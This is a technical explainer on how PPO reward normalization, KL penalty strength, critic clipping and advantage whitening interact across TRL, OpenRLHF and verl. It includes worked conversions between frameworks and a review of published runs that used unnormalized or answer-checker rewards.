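OpenRLHF's PPO example uses a β of 0.01, a fifth of TRL 1.9.0's default of 0.05, but it also turns on score normalization, so the two penalties can't be compared by β alone. The table compares them on the four-token response from the first section, which has a raw score of 5 and log ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. For OpenRLHF, we assume that the score came from its Llama 3 reward model and that the normalization flag applies the stored constants. For TRL's running statistics, the table uses the mean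 of 2.5 and standard deviation of 1.41 from the earlier example.

| Setup | Normalized score | β | Token-level rewards | Equivalent β on raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.11.4, defaults | 5 (unchanged) | 0.2 | −0.04, 0.02, −0.08, 4.98 | 0.2 |
| TRL 0.11.4, scaling and centering on | 1.77 | 0.2 | −0.04, 0.02, −0.08, 1.75 | 0.28 |
| TRL 1.9.0, defaults | 5 (unchanged) | 0.05 | −0.01, 0.005, −0.02, 4.995 | 0.05 |
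| OpenRLHF's PPO example | 1.64 | 0.01 | −0.002, 0.001, −0.004, 1.636 | 0.035 |

Measured on raw scores, OpenRLHF's penalty is only 1.4 times weaker than TRL's. Copying the β of 0.01 into TRL 1.9.0 with the same reward model would make the penalty 3.5 times weaker than in the original recipe. With the Pythia reward model, it would be more than ten times weaker.

This mistake is easy to make because the reward model loads easily in other libraries. OpenRLHF recommends naming the last layer `score` so that Hugging Face's standard classes can load the model. The loading code in its documentation returns that layer's output without using the stored mean and standard deviation. A reward model that gave normalized scores in OpenRLHF can therefore give raw scores elsewhere, with no warning.

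Other settings in units of reward need the same conversion. For OpenRLHF's Llama 3 reward model, this means multiplying a difference between rewards by 3.513. Converting a reward value means multiplying it by 3.513 and then adding the mean of −0.751.

| Setting | On normalized scores | Equivalent on raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Clipping distance for the critic's predictions | 0.5 | 1.76 |
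| Fixed reward for an unfinished response | −0.5 | −2.51 |
| Clipping range for scores | −10 to 10 | −35.9 to 34.4 |

TRL's default clipping distance for the critic is 0.2 in raw points. A critic moved from OpenRLHF's example to TRL could therefore change its predictions only about a ninth as much in each round before the clip took effect.

The effect of a mismatched critic depends on λ, which the frameworks set differently. At OpenRLHF's default of 1, a constant error in the critic's predictions shifts every advantage equally, and subtracting the batch mean removes the shift. At TRL's default of 0.95, the same error shifts advantages unevenly across tokens, as in the earlier example, so subtracting the mean removes only part of it. A critic with the wrong zero point could therefore go unnoticed in OpenRLHF and then push down the probability of end tokens after a move to TRL.

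OpenRLHF can also apply the KL penalty as a separate loss instead of including it in the reward. Advantage whitening then divides the reward's contribution by σ_A but leaves the penalty unchanged, so a penalty coefficient of β acts like βσ_A on the original reward scale. If σ_A falls from 1.2 to 0.3 during training, the penalty becomes a quarter as strong relative to the reward. OpenRLHF's mathematics example uses the separate loss with a coefficient of 0.00001, which isn't directly comparable to the 0.01 in its PPO example.

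### Applying the same correction twice

Applying a normalization twice can be harmless or can change the objective, depending on where its constants come from. Suppose a developer builds the stored mean and standard deviation into the reward model's last layer, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their gain and bias, but leaves both values in the configuration file. Turning on OpenRLHF's flag would then apply them again, so a raw score of 5 would become 1.64 and then 0.68. The two divisions are equivalent to dividing by 12.3, so a β of 0.01 would act like 0.12 on raw scores instead of 0.035. The policy would stay closer to the reference model than the developer intended, and the run might look like one that is just learning slowly.

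Running standardization doesn't accumulate in this way. If a developer sends scores from OpenRLHF's normalized reward server to TRL's earlier trainer, and the trainer subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation, the result is the same as for raw scores. The trainer computes the mean and standard deviation from the normalized scores, so its standardization cancels the server's normalization, along with any zero point set on reference demonstrations.

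Centering twice with a fixed mean moves the zero point too far. In the example batch, subtracting the demonstrations' average of 2 once gives −1, 0, 2 and 3, and subtracting it again gives −3, −2, 0 and 1. A critic that shares the new zero point adapts to the shift, but a fixed reward of −0.5 for unfinished responses would now be higher than the rewards of two of the four finished responses instead of one.

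Whitening advantages a second time over the same pool changes nothing, because they already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second whitening over smaller pools can change their signs, as in the earlier minibatch example. This can happen if a developer adds whitening to the training loop without noticing that verl's GAE function already whitens advantages.

### Logged rewards in different units

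TRL's earlier trainer logs two reward averages. `ppo/mean_scores` is the average score after normalization and clipping, while `env/reward_mean` is the average of whatever the developer passes to the logging function, which is the raw score in Hugging Face's example. The two averages can move in opposite directions. The table continues the earlier example, in which the average raw score rises steadily from 0 to 6 and the trainer standardizes scores with running statistics.

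| Point in the run | `env/reward_mean` | `ppo/mean_scores` |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the rise | 3 | 0.87 |
| End of the rise | 6 | 1.31 |
| Twice as many steps, if the score stays at 6 | 6 | 0.61 |
| Twice as many steps, if the score rises steadily to 7 | 7 | 0.86 |

In the last two cases, `ppo/mean_scores` falls even though the policy's raw score has held steady or improved. The running mean has risen toward the policy's current scores, so the same responses now get lower normalized scores. Someone watching only this curve could mistakenly stop a healthy run.

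The same mistake can happen automatically with the `push_to_hub_if_best_kwargs` option, which uploads the model whenever a batch's average score after normalization sets a new record. In the example, it would upload the policy with a raw score of 6 and skip the later one with a raw score of 7.

The logged KL terms also differ between versions. TRL's earlier trainer averages the negative penalty over tokens, whereas the guide for 1.9.0 describes `objective/non_score_reward` as β times the KL summed over the response. For a 40-token summary with a summed KL of 6 nats and a β of 0.05, the old log would show −0.0075 and the new one, by that description, 0.3. The guide's main measure of progress, `objective/rlhf_reward`, is the score minus this penalty. It therefore depends on the reward model's scale and β, so a higher value in one run doesn't mean that run has the better policy.

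The critic's explained variance is easier to compare, and TRL's earlier trainer logs it as `ppo/val/var_explained`. It equals 1 minus the critic's mean squared error divided by the variance of its targets. Multiplying every reward and prediction by ten multiplies both the error and the variance by a hundred, so the ratio stays the same. A sharp drop after switching frameworks would suggest that the critic and the rewards are no longer on the same scale.

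## PPO runs that leave scores unnormalized

Several successful PPO runs neither divided the scores by a standard deviation nor whitened the token-level rewards. Almost all still whitened the advantages, and some used a reward model whose scores were centered at zero.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

To test TRL's PPO trainer, Hugging Face trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The published command leaves reward whitening off. In separate comparisons, presumably with human-written summaries, GPT-4o mini picked the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time and those of the fine-tuned model it started from 33.0% of the time.

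Two kinds of normalization remained. The reward model came from Huang and colleagues, whose recipe shifts the scores so that reference summaries average zero. The trainer follows their implementation, which whitens the advantages.

Huang and colleagues got their best result without reward whitening. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model had a win rate of nearly 80% against human-written summaries, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This can't be compared directly with TRL's 64.7%, because both the model size and the judge differ. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer.

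The runs used the same learning rate and the same β of 0.05 for all three model sizes. That was reasonable because the reward models' scores had similar average standard deviations, between 1.4 and 1.9 points. With a standard deviation of 10.3, like the one stored with the small Pythia reward model in the previous section, the same β would have been five to eight times weaker relative to the scores.

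A single successful run, such as TRL's, is weak evidence that the recipe is reliable. Huang and colleagues used nearly the same recipe in the two 1-billion-parameter runs where their policy over-optimized the reward model.

In the reproduction's matched comparison, reward whitening lowered the win rate and shortened the summaries. The comparison doesn't show the effect of dividing the scores by a constant.

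### Reward models with different ranges

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* offers broader evidence because it trained a separate reward model on each of five preference datasets. The researchers started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, and used a β of 0.05. They did not normalize the scores or token-level rewards, but they whitened the advantages in each batch of 64 responses.

They didn't normalize the scores because *AlpacaFarm* hadn't, and they found PPO "quite robust" to differences in range. However, their comparison of five open-source implementations lists *AlpacaFarm* as whitening the token-level rewards. All five whitened the advantages, and theirs was the only one that neither normalized the scores nor whitened the token-level rewards.

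The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The fine-tuned model averaged 56.8. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
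| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO improved on the fine-tuned model with four of the five datasets. The decline with the fifth, Chatbot Arena, probably wasn't due to unnormalized scores, since DPO uses no reward scores and declined more. Most of the loss was in safety, where the fine-tuned model scored 91.8, PPO 79.4 and DPO 67.3.

These runs lasted about 900 updates, with one pass through the prompts. More passes brought no improvement and occasionally made training collapse. Because the runs were short, they provide little evidence about the slow drift that Zheng and colleagues observed late in training.

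The researchers also tuned β, which can partly substitute for rescaling. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter one, a lower β worked better, and they settled on 0.0325. They attribute this to larger reward models being harder to over-optimize, but a difference in scale could produce the same result. If the larger model's scores had a standard deviation 35% smaller, a β of 0.0325 would be as strong, relative to the scores, as 0.05 was for the smaller model. Comparing the two standard deviations would help separate these explanations.

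The sensitivity to β also limits the claimed robustness. Doubling the spread of the scores acts like halving β, so if a smaller β hurts performance, a large enough difference in range should hurt it too.

The implementation replaces the scores of truncated responses with a large negative number such as −10. Few reward models score ordinary responses that low, so the replacement usually works as a penalty even though the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. However, it also creates outliers for advantage whitening. Suppose 63 responses in a batch have advantages with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one truncated response is 12 points below their mean. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then 2.1, so after whitening, the differences among the other 63 are nearly 30% smaller than they would be without the outlier.

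These runs show that PPO can work without rescaling scores. None has a counterpart that differs only in standardizing them, so rescaling might still have improved the results or made β easier to choose. In the matched tests described earlier, rescaling with running statistics didn't prevent collapse.

### Rewards from an answer checker

On mathematics problems, a program can compare the final answer with a reference and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Developers know this range before training, and it doesn't vary the way score ranges do between reward models. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the rewards have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.5. If the rewards don't include a KL penalty, the critic only has to predict the probability of a correct answer.

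Without normalization, other settings also stay fixed relative to the reward range. If the checker gives 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, a clipping distance of 0.2 for the critic is always a fifth of the range. At a β of 0.05, 20 nats of KL divergence always cancel the gain from turning a wrong answer into a right one. If the checker gives −1 and 1 instead, the same β is half as strong relative to the rewards, and the same clipping distance is a tenth of the range.

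An unfinished response normally gets 0, like any other wrong answer, so it can't outscore a finished one. Excluding unfinished responses from training is riskier. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) excluded them from both the policy and critic updates, and the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. The critic had learned the average reward of finished responses only, and nothing in the updates discouraged reaching the length limit.

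Adding a second reward, such as one for correct formatting, brings back the problem of scale, because developers must decide how many points it is worth. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a format reward made no significant difference and omitted it.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) left rewards unnormalized in *VinePPO*. They cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which found PPO robust to unknown reward ranges, but their own reason is that their rewards are always 0 or 1. They still standardized the advantages over the whole batch and all devices. Giving truncated responses a reward of −1 brought no improvement.

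They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, after an extensive search for good PPO settings. The 7-billion-parameter PPO model reached 42.8% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their new method replaces the critic by having the policy generate nine continuations at each reasoning step and averaging their rewards to estimate that step's value. This gave higher accuracy on both datasets, with the rewards and the advantage normalization unchanged. It matched PPO's best accuracy in up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less computing time.

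The critic's errors, not the scale of the rewards, were therefore holding PPO back. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance, even though it did well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in its targets. It could presumably explain most of the variance by recognizing which problems were easy.

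A known range can also constrain the critic. An ordinary critic can predict a value of 3 when no reward exceeds 1. Qi and colleagues prevent this by passing its output z through an arctangent. For rewards between a and b, the prediction becomes

$$V = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{b-a}{\pi}\arctan z.$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 3 becomes 0.90. In a small test with λ = 0.99, training was stable only with this bound on predictions. Removing the bound in a run on 40,300 problems slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Developers can't set such a bound in advance for a learned reward model with unlimited scores.

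### Runs without a KL penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty and trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, using rewards of 0 or 1. They normalized the advantages over each batch, which contained 64 responses to each of 128 problems. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500. DeepSeek's comparable model, trained from the same base model with GRPO, scored 47.0% and 91.6% after about ten times as many training steps.

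In their ablations, adding a KL penalty to the reward or the loss slowed training and lowered final performance. One possible explanation is the length of the responses. In a response of 2,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats. At β = 0.05, that is a penalty of 1, enough to cancel the whole reward for a correct answer.

They also found that λ = 1 trained faster and more stably than λ = 0.95. With λ = 0.95, the early tokens of a long response depend almost entirely on the critic. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) later reused the same PPO and reward design for problems that combine images and text.

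Other recent work on checked answers keeps some KL penalty. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which studies hallucinations in models that process images, includes a PPO baseline with a correctness reward. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with the standard PPO in verl.

| PPO runs | Reward | KL penalty | λ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 0 or 1 | Separate loss, coefficient 0.0001 | 1 | Whitened over all devices |
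| Hu, Zhang and colleagues | 0 or 1 | None | 1 | Normalized over the batch |
| *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* | Correctness | In the token-level rewards | 0.95 | Normalized over the batch |
| Zhou and colleagues, mathematics | −1 or 1 | Separate loss, coefficient 0.001 | 1 | Probably whitened, as in verl's GAE function |

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* whitens advantages and uses no KL penalty, so rescaling its rewards would probably have had little direct effect on the policy. Whitening cancels any common factor in the rewards, and there is no KL penalty whose relative weight would change. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether learned reward models need normalization, since their scores have an unknown scale and are usually combined with a KL penalty.

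The final recipe of Qi and colleagues normalizes neither rewards nor advantages, but it also replaces PPO's clipping rule, so it isn't plain PPO.

### When nearly every response gets the same reward

Even when rewards have a fixed range, all the rewards in a batch can be the same. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being correct, about 60% of batches of 512 responses contain no correct answer. The rewards then don't show which responses were better, but whitening still turns small differences in the critic's predictions into a full-sized update. The same happens when every response is correct.

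If a batch contains only a few correct answers, whitening gives each a very large weight, as it does with rare failures. This helps the policy learn from a rare good solution, but it gives a lucky guess the same weight.

Larger batches and a better choice of problems both reduce the risk of a batch with no correct answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used 8,192 responses per batch, so at a 0.1% success rate the chance of getting no correct answer is only about 0.03%. It also removed problems that a model never solved or solved too often. For a final stage of 100 steps, it then selected about 13,000 hard problems that its model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

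Identical rewards for all responses to a problem hinder PPO less than GRPO. They make all of GRPO's advantages zero, as *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes, and the paper's method adds rewards for verified intermediate steps. In PPO, if the critic expects a 30% success rate and all eight responses fail, each has a raw advantage of −0.3 at λ = 1, so the policy still learns from them.

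### Unequal noise between problems

Even when rewards vary enough overall, some problems can dominate the critic's training. Zhou and colleagues split the expected squared gradient of the critic's last layer into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L\|^2 \mid s\big] = \|h(s)\|^2\Big[\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)\Big].$$

Here s is the prompt, h(s) is the input to the last layer and R is the final reward. The first term in the brackets is the critic's error, which shrinks as the critic learns. The second term is noise that remains even when the critic is exactly right. With rewards of −1 and 1, this noise is 1 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 0.23 for one that it solves 15 times in 16. The first problem therefore has over four times as much influence on the squared gradient, even though the critic may have nothing left to learn from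 it.

Their remedy is to divide each problem's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, with a minimum divisor, and to rescale the resulting weights to average 1. This changes neither the rewards the policy receives nor the critic's ideal prediction, which is still the problem's mean reward.

One experiment tested this weighting with a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with graded scores, keeping the other settings fixed. Without the weighting, performance dropped and then recovered when the critic made one update per batch, but collapsed permanently when it made four. With the weighting, runs with either number of updates kept their gains. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant could not have balanced the problems, because it would have scaled the noise by the same factor for every problem.
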